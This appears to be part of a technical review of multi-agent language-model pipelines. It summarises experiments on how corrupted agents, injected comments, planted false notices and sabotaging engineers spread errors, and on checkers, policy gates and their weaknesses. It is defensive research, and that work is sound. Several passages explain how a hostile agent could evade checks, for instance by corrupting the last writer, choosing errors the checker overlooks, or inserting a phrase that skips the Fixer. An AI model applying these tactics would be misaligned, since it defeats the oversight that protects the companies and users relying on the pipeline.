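Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate two tendencies. The table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds that a language model chooses a particular verdict.

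| Model | Another agent has just given this verdict in the same round | The model gave this verdict in the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.20 | 8.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.21 | 2.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.03 | 4.39 |

GPT-4.1 followed a verdict that it read before giving its own more readily than any other model, but it was also the least likely to change a verdict it had already given. In debates with Claude where both models answered simultaneously, it revised its first verdict only 3.1% of the time. This pattern would give an advantage to the first speaker, because the next agent would adopt its answer and then defend it. The pattern also fits the ring experiment by Chataigner and colleagues, in which A1 had already answered once and changed its final decision less often than A5 did in the chain.

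These models are now old, and each experiment ran only once. The disputes have no correct answer, so deferring to another agent can't make a model's verdict wrong. A model might defer less when checking an invoice whose amounts can be verified. Not all language models defer, either. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less likely to choose a verdict if another agent had just given it.

The stopping rule also affects which position is most dangerous. If two agents agree in the first round, the debate ends after one answer each, so no later round can undo the first speaker's influence. A corrupted second speaker can prolong the debate by disagreeing, but its verdict prevails only if the other agent accepts it.

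### When the effect of order fades

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found that speaking order had only a temporary effect. Their agents played a Republican, a Democrat and an American without a party, and debated in all six possible speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and another model scored the agents' attitudes from 1 to 7.

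Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents began further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whoever had spoken first. Bandaru and colleagues report significance levels for this test but no effect sizes, so the size of the early difference is unclear.

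Xu and colleagues, by contrast, still found an order effect in the fourth round. Two differences probably explain this, though neither explanation has been tested directly. Extra rounds weaken the influence of an opening statement, as in the relay model, so it fades more over ten rounds than over four. The agents also had different goals. In the multiple-choice debates, most of the movement toward agreement came in the first four rounds, and agents that agree have little reason to reopen the question. The political agents had fixed loyalties and no verdict to reach, so their disagreement kept the debate going.

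A fading order effect is also only partly reassuring when one agent is corrupted. The political agents spoke in every round, but a corrupted agent can save its best argument for the last round.

Xu and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2026) took independently written views from several agents and changed only the order in which a debating agent read them. Views placed later had more influence. This result is compatible with an advantage for speaking first, because that agent changes what the others write, which could not happen with views written independently.

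### Four questions about a pipeline

Four questions account for most of the differences between these results:

1. Who is the last writer?
2. Do later agents see the original task or only the previous answer?
3. Is the harm a wrong answer, or content that a later agent would have to refuse?
4. Does the result come from the last agent or from a vote?

The table applies them to each system. For the systems without an attacker, the last column shows which position had the most influence.

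| System | Last writer | What later agents see | Harm or change | Source of the result | Worst position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of five identical agents | A5 | Case file and previous answer | Biased decision | Last agent | Generally the later ones, with A5 untested |
| ChatDev | Last agent to edit the product | Conversation so far | Content to refuse | Finished product | Executives, who act early |
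| Solver chain | Decider | Request and earlier work | Content to refuse | Last agent | Solver |
| Hierarchy | Synthesizer | Request and three analyses | Content to refuse | Last agent | Synthesizer |
| Debate with one stronger model | None | Question and transcript | Right or wrong answer, no attacker | Vote | First |
| Moral verdicts | None | Dispute and transcript | Contested verdict, no attacker | Agreement | First, if the next model is compliant |
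| Political debate | None | Scenario and transcript | Shift in attitude, no attacker | No joint result | First, in early rounds only |

A hostile last writer can dictate the result, but none of the chain experiments measured this directly. Chataigner and colleagues left out A5, and Chen and colleagues used a Decider that was unaligned but still cooperative.

The Decider and the Synthesizer were equally unaligned and both wrote the final answer, so the difference between their results needs another explanation. One possible reason, also an inference, is that the Synthesizer had more material to choose from. If each honest Analyzer produced something harmful in 17% of cases, independently of the others, at least one of the three would do so in 43%. An unaligned Synthesizer could pick that analysis, while the Decider received a single line of work in which each agent had built on the one before.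 The 43% is probably too high, because three copies of one model are not independent. The Synthesizer's actual rate was even higher, so it must have added some of the harmful content itself, perhaps because its role prompt instructs it to compare the analyses and decide.

A vote removes the last writer's control, and the relay model for shared transcripts predicts that the first speaker then has the most influence. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this prediction, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of voting because they didn't run the same debates with the last agent's answer as the final one.

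An early error fades faster when later agents can see the original task. In the chain of five identical agents, each agent after A1 could check the previous answer against the case file, so there were several chances to correct an error from A1. If later agents saw only the previous answer, a corrupted early agent would probably be almost as dangerous as a late one, but no study in the table tests such a chain.

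The Solver chain seems to break this rule, since every agent in it could read the harmful request. The third question offers a possible explanation. An agent can notice a wrong answer by solving the problem again, but when it reviews a harmful text for mistakes, it may never consider whether anyone should have written it. The Verifier's instructions are to check that the draft answers the question, that the method, algebra, units and rounding are correct, and that the answer has the required form, but they don't include a check for safety. A refusal would even fail the first check, because it does not answer the question.

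The figures are consistent with this account. With all four agents unaligned, the chain gave 87 harmful answers. Putting honest agents in the last three positions reduced the number only to 68, so about 78% of the harmful answers remained, or roughly 92% per handoff. An honest Solver followed by three unaligned agents gave 65, so one honest agent in first place prevented about as many harmful answers as three in the last three positions. Both comparisons rest on single runs.

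Refusal has a second effect that makes early positions more dangerous. If the Solver declines, the next agents have nothing to verify or correct, and one of them would have to write the harmful content from scratch, which an unaligned agent that sticks to its role will seldom do. This may also explain ChatDev's results, where a reviewer with a hostile prompt has no program to review if the executives have already refused. If so, neither rank nor order would be the underlying cause, although the experiment cannot confirm this.

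### Applying the questions to the invoice chain

The four answers support the relay model's ranking for the invoice chain, with A5 the most dangerous position and A4 probably next. The results from ChatDev and the Solver chain don't justify protecting A1 first unless A1 is the agent an attacker can reach most easily.

The answer changes if the company uses the same five agents to write letters to customers and an attacker wants a threatening one. A1 writes the draft, A2 to A4 check the facts and the wording, and A5 sends it. An A1 that has merely lost its tendency to refuse could do more harm than an A5 that has lost it too. A hostile A5 would still be worse than either, because it can replace the letter before sending it. If the five agents instead debate the invoice and then vote, the first speaker deserves the most attention, especially if the second tends to agree with what it reads.

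Two fairly easy experiments would test these explanations. One would repeat the placement test on the Solver chain, using mathematics problems and a deliberately wrong answer at each position. If the type of harm explains why the Solver is the most dangerous position, the most dangerous position should move toward the end of the chain. The other would keep the harmful requests but tell the unaligned Decider to ignore its predecessors and answer the request itself. If its attack success rate stayed near 19%, that would be evidence against the argument about the last writer.

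## Controlling what each agent sees, passes on and may do

A company can limit a corrupted agent's influence without adding or reordering agents. It can control what each agent reads, what a handoff may contain, which values software compares along the way, and which actions the pipeline may carry out. Controls on reading and handoffs can help if one of A1 to A4 is corrupted, but limiting A5, which writes last, requires a check between its verdict and the payment.

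### Access to the evidence

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) measured how far a manipulation travels when later agents have evidence of their own. The agents judged 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, which sought to remove 31 legislators and one mayor from office. Each agent received the same background from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. It then gave a stance from −3 (strongly against recall) to +3 (strongly for it), a confidence value and a short reason, and passed all three to the next agent. Six three-agent chains covered every order of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three more used a single model throughout.

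The manipulation was ten real comments from the social network Threads, about 80% of them in favor of recall. The researchers showed the comments to the first agent only, to all three agents, or to none. They measured the shift as the difference in stance from the same chain without the comments, rescaled to a range of −1 to +1. The table shows the result when only the first agent saw the comments.

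| Agent | Shift toward recall | Share of the previous agent's shift |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.171 | |
| Second | 0.105 | 61% |
| Third | 0.078 | 74% |

The first agent shifted by about half a step on the seven-point scale, and less than half of that shift reached the third agent. When all three agents saw the comments, the shift in the second and third agents was 0.032 higher on average, an increase of about one-third.

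The percentages in the last column are retention rates as defined in the relay model, and they average about 0.68 per handoff. If retention stayed in this range, between a fifth and a quarter of the first agent's shift would reach a fifth agent. This estimate is extrapolated from one political topic with one run per case.

Hsu and colleagues explain the decline by re-anchoring, in which each agent partly returns to its own reading of the evidence. To test this, they had each model judge every case from the evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from the one it had reached by itself. The agent then changed the stance 42% of the time, and in 22% of cases it returned exactly to its own judgment. On average, it moved 24% of the way back to that judgment. The prompt encouraged this because it instructed agents to use the previous judgment only for reference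 and to form their own. Re-anchoring may well be weaker in a pipeline where agents are instructed to build on earlier work.

Agents copied the stance they received 76% of the time when it came from the same model and 53% of the time when it came from a different one. This is a concern for the invoice chain, where all five agents are copies of the same model. The shift in later agents averaged 0.116 in single-model chains and 0.079 in mixed chains, but that difference could be due to chance.

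The choice of model for the first agent mattered more. The comments moved Claude by 0.28, GPT by 0.17 and Gemini by 0.07. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but a builder can run the same comparison on the pipeline's task before deciding which model should read outside material.

An agent with access to the evidence can still be misled by a wrong handoff. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five receiving models on five benchmarks. They took the questions that a model answered correctly from its evidence alone and added a message from another agent. The message overturned 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11.1%). The highest rate for any combination of model and benchmark was 32%. These rates include questions on which the message was right, so the rate after a wrong message must be higher. In 77 of 82 cases that the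 researchers examined, the receiver adopted the specific wrong answer in the message.

Telling the receiver to prioritize its evidence did not reduce the problem, and neither did letting it answer before it read the message. The second result weakens the earlier suggestion that A1 in the ring resisted the attack because it had already answered once.

Evidence is still worth providing because it helps agents when none of them is corrupted. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate in debates without an attacker from 74.6% to 36.4% on two question-answering benchmarks. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results.

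Later agents also need the user's original instructions. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 600 harmless tasks, when multi-agent systems lost a limit the user had set, they most often lost it at the first handoff. Linking each high-impact action to the original request preserved the limit and only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed.

The recall experiment cleanly separated reliable evidence from manipulated comments. An invoice is harder to handle because it is both the evidence and the attacker's means of reaching the agents. The company can still give all five agents the purchase order, the delivery record and its own database entry for the supplier. It can restrict emails and cover letters to one agent, since the others can reach a verdict without them.

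### What a handoff contains

Hsu and colleagues also varied what each agent passed on, again showing the comments only to the first agent.

| Contents of the handoff | Average drift of the second and third agents |
|---|---|
| Stance, confidence and reason | 0.097 |
| Reason only | 0.067 |
| Stance and confidence only | 0.021 |

Drift here is the distance between an agent's stance in the chain and its stance when given only the evidence. The researchers did not run the shorter formats without the comments, so some of the drift in those formats may have causes other than the comments. With the full message, drift was 0.097, close to the shift of 0.091 measured against an untouched chain.

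Dropping the reason reduced the drift by almost four fifths. Much of the influence therefore comes from the written reason, and a bare verdict seems easy to discount. The experiment doesn't show whether the reason's arguments or its wording are responsible, and a reason can also state a verdict in words.

These results seem to favor passing on only verdicts, but Hsu and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lose under that restriction. They could not measure accuracy, because the question of whether to recall an official has no undisputed right answer.

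Other work shows that the loss can be large when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose A2 can see only which of two products the company ordered, and A3 only which one arrived. If both products are equally likely, each agent has to report a 50% chance of a match whatever it sees. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these percentages, but they could determine whether the products match by exchanging the product names.

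Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested 60 cases of this kind, in which one agent knew an order's requirements and another knew the product's specifications. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while a model that received the underlying facts got all 60 right. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly the right probabilities, so for them the loss of accuracy came entirely from sending probabilities instead of facts. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three agents each had an independent sensor reading from the same machine.

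Every agent in the invoice chain can read the whole file, so passing on only a verdict loses less information. But if A2 notices that one digit of the bank account differs from the supplier's record and passes on only "reject", A3 won't know where to look.

Removing the message altogether usually does more harm than good. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, removing a correct message lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points, while removing a wrong one raised it by only 1.7 to 10.9 points. Removal therefore improves overall accuracy only if most of the removed messages are wrong, at least 66% on a database task and 94% on one of the question-answering tasks. Unless a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, a company shouldn't cut off every agent because one might be corrupted.

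A compromise between a full explanation and a bare verdict is to let each agent choose which facts to send while software copies the values from the source. Chu and Shen did this to control their experiment, but it also has a security benefit. For example, A2 could pass on "reject" with a reference to the bank account, and the software would show A3 both account numbers. A corrupted A2 could still hide facts or choose misleading ones, but it could not misquote them or add a persuasive argument.

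*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses a similar idea to defend against injected text. According to *PIPES* (2026), it lets only values of restricted types pass from untrusted material to the trusted part of the system. A number or a choice from a fixed list leaves little room for an instruction, but the value can still be false. For example, A1 could report €900 for an invoice of €9,000.

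A structured format gives little protection by itself. It helps mainly because software can check it. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one agent extracted a user's requirements and passed them to two workers and a merging agent, which made the final decision. With the model Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the system broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with free text and 56.2% with JSON, a standard format for structured data. When an attacker altered a requirement in transit, both formats failed in 91.7% of runs.

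It can also preserve details that agents tend to drop when they rephrase a message. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested models that approve or refuse actions by giving them a note that said a risky action was authorized. Removing the mark "unverified" from the note raised approval from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B. Even without an attacker, models that compressed notes for storage lost the unverified status in 36% to 90% of cases.

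Hu recommends attaching such a status to the claim as a separate field. In the invoice chain, software could record whether an employee had confirmed a new bank account by phone, and no agent should be able to edit that field. With the mark in place, however, Qwen2.5-14B also refused every safe request in one of the tests.

### Influence that leaves no trace in the transcript

The recall experiment suggests that a company that kept full explanations and read them for signs of manipulation would miss most of the influence. A GPT-4.1 judge checked whether the exposed agents' reasons included any specific claim taken from the ten comments. It did not count similar opinions or points that an agent could have drawn from the official evidence.

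The judge found no injected claim in 95.1% of the reasons. The agents that wrote those reasons still shifted by 0.147 on average, almost as much as the whole group. The reasons were more negative in tone than those from the runs without comments, but a reader with only one transcript could not make that comparison. The 95.1% figure comes from one model, whose judgments the researchers did not check against those of human readers.

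Comparing verdicts is more promising than searching for borrowed claims. The company could run A1 twice on the same invoice, once with the supplier's cover letter and once without it, and have an employee review any invoice whose verdict changes. This requires one extra model call per invoice. It can detect when the letter has swayed an honest A1, but a hostile operator who controls A1 can return the same verdict both times.

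### Fixed checks at each handoff

Ordinary software can compare a handoff with written rules and block it if it breaks one. A corrupted agent cannot persuade a fixed check to let a handoff through, as it can with the model-based checkers discussed in the next section. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that sits between agents and compares each handoff with a contract, a versioned record of limits, approved parties, required fields and similar rules. The system uses no language model, so the same handoff and contract always give the same result.

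*Maat* has seven groups of checks, which cover the workflow's plan, the content of each handoff, how thoroughly to check it, whether agents stay within their roles, whether they are still working properly, when to cut off an agent that keeps failing, and whether names and values stay the same between handoffs. It also applies rules specific to the business. In one demonstration, an agent applied a 40% discount although the contract allowed only 10%, and *Maat* stopped the handoff before the next agent could issue the invoice. In another case, it stopped an insurance payout of €1,310 that should have been €810.

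Elina tested *Maat* on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 522 trials compared runs without checks, runs with warnings only, and runs in which a violation could stop the work. Elina planted errors in data that the agents treated as reliable, then reviewed all 94 runs that *Maat* stopped.

| Reason for the stop | Cases |
|---|---|
| Planted error | 45 |
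| Genuine error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| Case the agent could not decide | 1 |
| False alarm on correct work | 35 |

The first version of the article reported better scores in all six workflows, but some of its scoring programs had counted false alarms as successes. The corrected version leaves out pairs of runs that included a stop not explained by a verified error. On the remaining pairs, scores rose by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and hardly changed in software development. Leaving out the false alarms makes *Maat* look better. When Elina counted those stops as failed work, four of the six workflows scored lower with the checks than without them.

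The false alarms came from faults in the checks. In 22 cases, *Maat* carried over a failure count from earlier trials and switched to its strictest setting, where it missed source references the agents had supplied. In 8 others, it treated an answer that was correctly empty, such as a patient with no known allergies, as missing data. Elina has since corrected these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported a new live test. Elina's company keeps part of the system secret, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results.

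A company that installs such checks should therefore start with warnings only and review each one before letting the software stop any work. The checks will probably protect less well against an attacker than these trials suggest. The planted errors were not adapted to the rules, but a corrupted agent that knows the discount limit can give 10% to a customer who deserves none. The checks also miss false statements that break no rule.

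The check also needs reference values that the corrupted agent cannot change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues had their first agent turn the user's requirements into rules that software could evaluate. The software signed the list of rules and later checked the final decision against it. In tests with Qwen3-8B under attack, 9.0% of runs broke a requirement, compared with 69.4% for plain JSON. Much of this improvement came from refusing to act, since the system stopped nearly every run in which someone had altered the list in transit.

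The attacker could still interfere before the software signed the list. Adding one line to the text that the first agent read raised the share of runs with a broken requirement from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Gemma-4-12B. In every one of these failures, the list was already wrong when the software signed it. Further checks before signing blocked all of these attacks, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The designers of these checks also knew the attacks when they wrote the list of suspicious phrases, so an attack with different wording might get through.

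In the invoice chain, the software should therefore take the ordered amount directly from the purchasing system. If it takes the amount from A1's summary, a corrupted A1 controls both the handoff and the amount used to check it.

Checking early handoffs is better than waiting for the finished result, because errors become harder to recognize as agents rewrite them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted falsehoods through a pipeline of a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. A retrieval-based detector caught 91.9% of them in the researcher's output but only 67.1% in the reviewer's. The company still needs a check after A5.

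### Separating judgment from permission

In the invoice chain, the company could treat A5's verdict as a request and let separate software decide whether the pipeline may fulfil it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this arrangement in a pipeline with four members:

1. The Supervisor, a fixed program without a language model, passes the task along.
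2. The Researcher gathers information.
3. The Validator approves or refuses the proposed action.
4. The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records.

The Executor acts only if the approval comes with a token and an independent policy check allows the action. The token has a cryptographic signature that ties it to one task, and it works only once. The policy check is based on the type of action and the data it would affect, and ignores everything the agents have written.

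The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In their strongest attack, they replaced the Validator with a program that approved everything and held the signing key. The Executor carried out every unsafe task without protection and none with both protections, even though the Validator remained corrupted. The researchers then tested each protection on its own.

| Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out |
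|---|---|
| None | All |
| Signed token only | All |
| Policy check only | None |
| Token and policy check | None |

The policy check provided all the protection here. The token could not have helped, because an attacker with the key can sign a false approval as easily as a true one. As in the ring protocols, a signature shows who approved something but not whether they should have. Against an attacker without the key, the token should prevent forged or reused approvals, but Safin and colleagues did not test this.

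The perfect score is little evidence of how hard it is to write a good policy. In the main tests, the policy was a copy of the labels the researchers used to score the tasks, so it could not be wrong. They repeated the attack with a handwritten list of permitted actions and got the same result, but they had also written the tasks. The comparison in the table also comes from a single run of the 60 tasks with one model.

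A permission check can only block actions, so it cannot correct an overcautious agent. In a second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task had already been approved. This never led to an unsafe action, even without the protections, but it caused the Validator to block about half of the safe tasks. A saboteur could use this attack to disrupt the company's payments to suppliers, because rejecting a genuine invoice requires no permission.

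### Decisions that are wrong but permitted

The policy in this experiment could detect every unsafe task from the action and the data involved. Forged invoices are harder to detect, because paying one is the same action as paying a genuine one. The company can write rules that catch some forged invoices, but each rule will miss others.

| Rule in the payment system | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
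| The supplier is on the approved list | Invoices from invented suppliers | Forgeries in the name of a real supplier |
| Money goes only to the account on file | Payments redirected to the attacker | False claims by the supplier itself |
| The amount matches the order and the delivery record | Inflated invoices | Invoices for orders that an accomplice placed and confirmed |
| Total payments stay below €20,000 a day | Larger losses in one day | Repeated losses below the limit |

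The agents must not be able to edit the supplier list or the accounts on file. If A1 updates supplier records from incoming mail, an attacker can get an account changed and, a week later, send an invoice that satisfies every rule.

Suppose 40 of the company's 50 test forgeries break at least one of these rules. A corrupted A5 that approves everything can then get at most 10 of them paid, so its attack success rate falls from 100% to 20%. The same limit applies to a corrupted agent at any other position, so the damage depends less on position. The rules offer no protection against the remaining 10 forgeries, which A5 can approve as before.

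Rules work best when the output is an action with a few checkable values. If the agents write a medical summary or a letter to a customer, a rule can restrict who receives the text and which files the agents may open, but it cannot determine whether the text is true.

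## Adding a checker after the agents that might be corrupted

Where fixed rules fall short, a company can add a checker, which is an agent or program that looks for errors in earlier agents' work and, in some designs, repairs them. A checker that runs after the last writer can catch errors that no earlier agent can see.

### A hostile engineer, with and without a fixer

McAllister and colleagues tested a checker in their linear version of MetaGPT, in which the engineer writes the code and the QA engineer reviews it. The agents worked on the 164 Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark, and the researchers used the benchmark's tests to check whether the final code was correct. In the attacked runs, they prompted the engineer to plant subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and to write comments that would mislead the QA engineer. They tried ten open models, five from Qwen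 3.5 and five from Gemma 3, with 0.27 to 27 billion parameters, and used the same model for all agents in a run.

In the original chain, the QA engineer's report had no effect on the code. A second version added a Fixer. If the QA engineer reported a problem, the Fixer read the report and wrote the final code. Otherwise, the engineer's code was final. The table shows the share of problems solved by the four largest models.

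| Model | Honest engineer, no Fixer | Hostile engineer, no Fixer | Honest engineer, Fixer | Hostile engineer, Fixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.46% | 70.73% | 92.68% | 92.07% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.56% | 43.90% | 97.56% | 96.95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.15% | 56.71% | 83.54% | 78.66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.15% | 60.37% | 83.54% | 81.10% |

With the largest Qwen model, the hostile engineer lowered the original chain's score by 53.66 percentage points, or 88 problems. With the Fixer added, the loss was 0.61 points, or one problem. The six smaller models lost less than 8 points even without a Fixer. McAllister and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at carrying out sabotage but also better at finding and repairing it.

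The original chain was fragile because the engineer was the last agent to write, so no later agent could repair its work. Huang and colleagues found linear chains less resilient than other structures, but their chain also lacked a final repair step, so the result may be due more to that than to the linear order.

The Fixer had the task description and all the earlier plans, so it could have written each program from scratch. In one published example it changed a single number in the engineer's code, but the pass rates don't show how often it repaired the code rather than replacing it. The difference hardly matters for a short function, but it does in a large project, where starting over is rarely an option.

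With the four models in the table, 19 problems that the honest chain solved still failed despite the check. In 7 cases the QA engineer approved the buggy code, and in 11 it reported a problem but the Fixer's code still failed. The remaining case was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which skipped the Fixer whenever the report contained the phrase "NO_ISSUES". The QA engineer had found the bug, but its report recommended retesting until the status was "NO_ISSUES". This was the only failure with the largest Qwen model. An attacker who knew of the fault could have put the phrase in a code comment, hoping the QA engineer would quote it.

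The attack was also limited in ways that made checking easier. Only the engineer was hostile, and its prompt never changed. A hostile architect could corrupt the design that the QA engineer and the Fixer rely on, and an attacker who saw the QA reports could learn which bugs get through. HumanEval problems are short enough to inspect in one pass, and McAllister and colleagues expect subtle bugs in larger projects to be harder to find.

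### What the checker can read or run

The Fixer could read the original task, but the aggregator in the short chain tested in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* had only the worker's report. When the attacker fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were corrupted as often as before. The aggregators included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem was a lack of evidence rather than a lack of ability.

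These sources were short fictional passages that stated the answer outright. Gong and colleagues found that another agent's message can override a correct reading of the evidence, so a checker will probably do worse when the evidence is longer or more ambiguous.

Another agent's report on the evidence is a poor substitute for reading it directly. In another experiment from the same study, Claude Opus 5 answered questions from a store of files that included forged records. The forgeries were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct and lacked a line that every genuine record had. When Opus read the files itself, it pointed out the missing line in all 180 runs and accepted the forged claim once. When it had to rely on reports from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, only 96 of the 180 reports mentioned the problem, and Opus accepted the claim 75 times. Of those 96 reports, 21 still led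 to the wrong answer.

A separate test on such a file store compared two kinds of verifier. Without a verifier, the system gave the attacker's answer in 15 of 40 trials. A grounded verifier, which required the reading agent to quote the original record, cut this to 3. A skeptical verifier, which was told only that the files might be unreliable, cut it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance, so the test shows only that the skeptical verifier worked about as well as the grounded one.

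This does not contradict the result for the aggregators. The genuine record was still in the store, so a suspicious agent could presumably check it. An aggregator that sees only a report can distrust it but can't find the right answer. The comparison counted only accepted forgeries, so it doesn't show how many genuine records a skeptical verifier would reject.

If the output is a program, running it is better than reading it. The QA engineer in the MetaGPT experiment never ran the code. With Gemma 3 27B, it approved a function that returned the wrong one of two equal values, and cited an invented test result for an input on which the function fails. Running the function on that input would have exposed the bug.

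### The power to change or stop the result

Giving an agent the role of reviewer does not by itself protect a pipeline. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false notice in the first or central agent's instructions, saying that a data source had moved, and tracked its spread through six multi-agent frameworks. Every agent ended up relying on the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. The descriptions of all six systems include a reviewer or QA role. The notice was plausible, and a reviewer that read only the other agents' work probably had nothing to check it against.

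Xie and colleagues then built a checker that reads every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Depending on the setting, it looks up none, some or all of the doubtful claims in a knowledge base. If it finds a false claim, it blocks the message and returns it to the sender for rewriting. In the strictest setting, the final result was free of the planted error in 94% of attacked runs. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking, the figure fell to 3.1%, hardly better than the 2.2% without any defense. Detection without blocking also used almost five times as many tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for.

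Blocking alone can leave little finished work, however. For comparison, Xie and colleagues adapted two existing guards to the same systems.

| Checker | Result free of the planted error | Result both usable and free of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checker, strictest setting | 94% | 93% |
| AGrail, which replaces unsafe messages with a placeholder | 79% | 11% |
| Control-flow guard, which rejects forbidden handoffs | 76% | 16% |

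The two guards usually stopped the error by halting the task. They might do better in systems designed around them, but this result is plausible because replacing a message with a placeholder leaves the next agent without input. The claim checker instead sends the message back with the reason for the rejection, which gives an honest sender a chance to correct it.

### Errors unlike those of the agents it checks

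A checker with the same weaknesses as the agents before it will approve their mistakes. In the same experiments, asking each agent to review its own messages before sending them kept only 32% of results free of the error. When the attacker presented the false claim as an instruction that fit the task, the share of error-free results was between 0.8% and 5.8%, depending on the framework.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness with questions about medical images. Each of six small open models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would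 accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

In the MetaGPT experiment, the QA engineer and the Fixer could notice the planted bugs despite running on the same model as the saboteur, because the bugs were not the model's natural mistakes. An honest copy could solve most of the problems, so it could also see what was wrong with the sabotaged code. An attacker who can study the checker would instead choose errors that the model tends to overlook.

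Using another company's model as the checker helps only to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. When two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time, according to a figure cited in *Pramana* (2026). *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap among three recent models from different companies. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared on average 16.1% of their errors when checking research tasks and 20.6% when checking coding tasks. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges of two different kinds and from different vendors tended to be wrong in the same places.

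These findings are compatible. If two judges each err on 10% of cases independently, they share only 10% of their errors, so an overlap of 16% or 21% can be fairly low and still higher than chance. The overlap on the builder's own task matters most, and the builder can easily measure it by giving two candidate checkers the same planted errors and counting those that both miss.

The checker shouldn't be much weaker than the agents it checks. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), wrong answers from stronger models are harder to reject because they contain fewer obvious contradictions.

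### When the checker is corrupted

A checker that can rewrite the result becomes the last writer. A corrupted Fixer could return any program, though McAllister and colleagues did not test this. In the relay model, the Fixer's multiplier is 1, the same as the engineer's in the original chain. The Fixer protects against a corrupted engineer, but an attacker who can choose which agent to corrupt will choose the Fixer, so the worst case is as bad as before.

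A corrupted QA engineer is less dangerous because it cannot edit the code. If it approves everything, the honest engineer's program stays unchanged. If it reports false bugs, they do harm only when the Fixer believes them and damages the program while trying to fix them.

An agent added to check the Fixer could also be corrupted, so it would need its own checker. *Pramana* describes a similar regress in measuring a judge's accuracy, which requires known correct answers, and getting better answers requires a stronger judge. There are at least three ways to limit the damage from a corrupted checker.

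**A deterministic test** is ordinary software that runs the program on prepared inputs or compares the invoice with the purchasing records. As with the fixed checks described earlier, no agent can persuade it, but incorrect work can still pass. Tests can also run after a Fixer, so that the repaired code is used only if it passes.

If the checker can only reject payments, a forged invoice gets paid only if A5 approves it and the checker lets it through. If only one of them is corrupted, the other can still stop the payment. However, a corrupted checker can block every genuine payment. The arrangement also fails if an instruction hidden in the invoice corrupts both agents, which is a reason to have the checker work from the company's own records where possible.

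If two checkers must both approve a result, neither can get it through alone. But either can block it, and a false alarm from either is enough to reject a good result, so false rejections are more common than with one checker.

### A worked example

Suppose the company receives 1,000 genuine and 20 forged invoices a month. The honest chain approves all the genuine ones and 2 of the forgeries. An honest language-model checker misses 20% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine invoices. A deterministic test also misses 20% of forgeries but wrongly rejects only 1% of genuine invoices. All errors are independent. In the first two columns of figures, the corrupted agent approves everything.

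| Design | Forgeries paid, A5 corrupted | Forgeries paid, one checker corrupted | Genuine invoices held up, no attack | Agents that could block every payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Checker that can change the verdict | 4 | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| Checker that can only reject | 4 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Deterministic test | 4 | – | 10 | 1 |
| Two checkers that must both approve | 0.8 | 0.4 | 98 | 3 |

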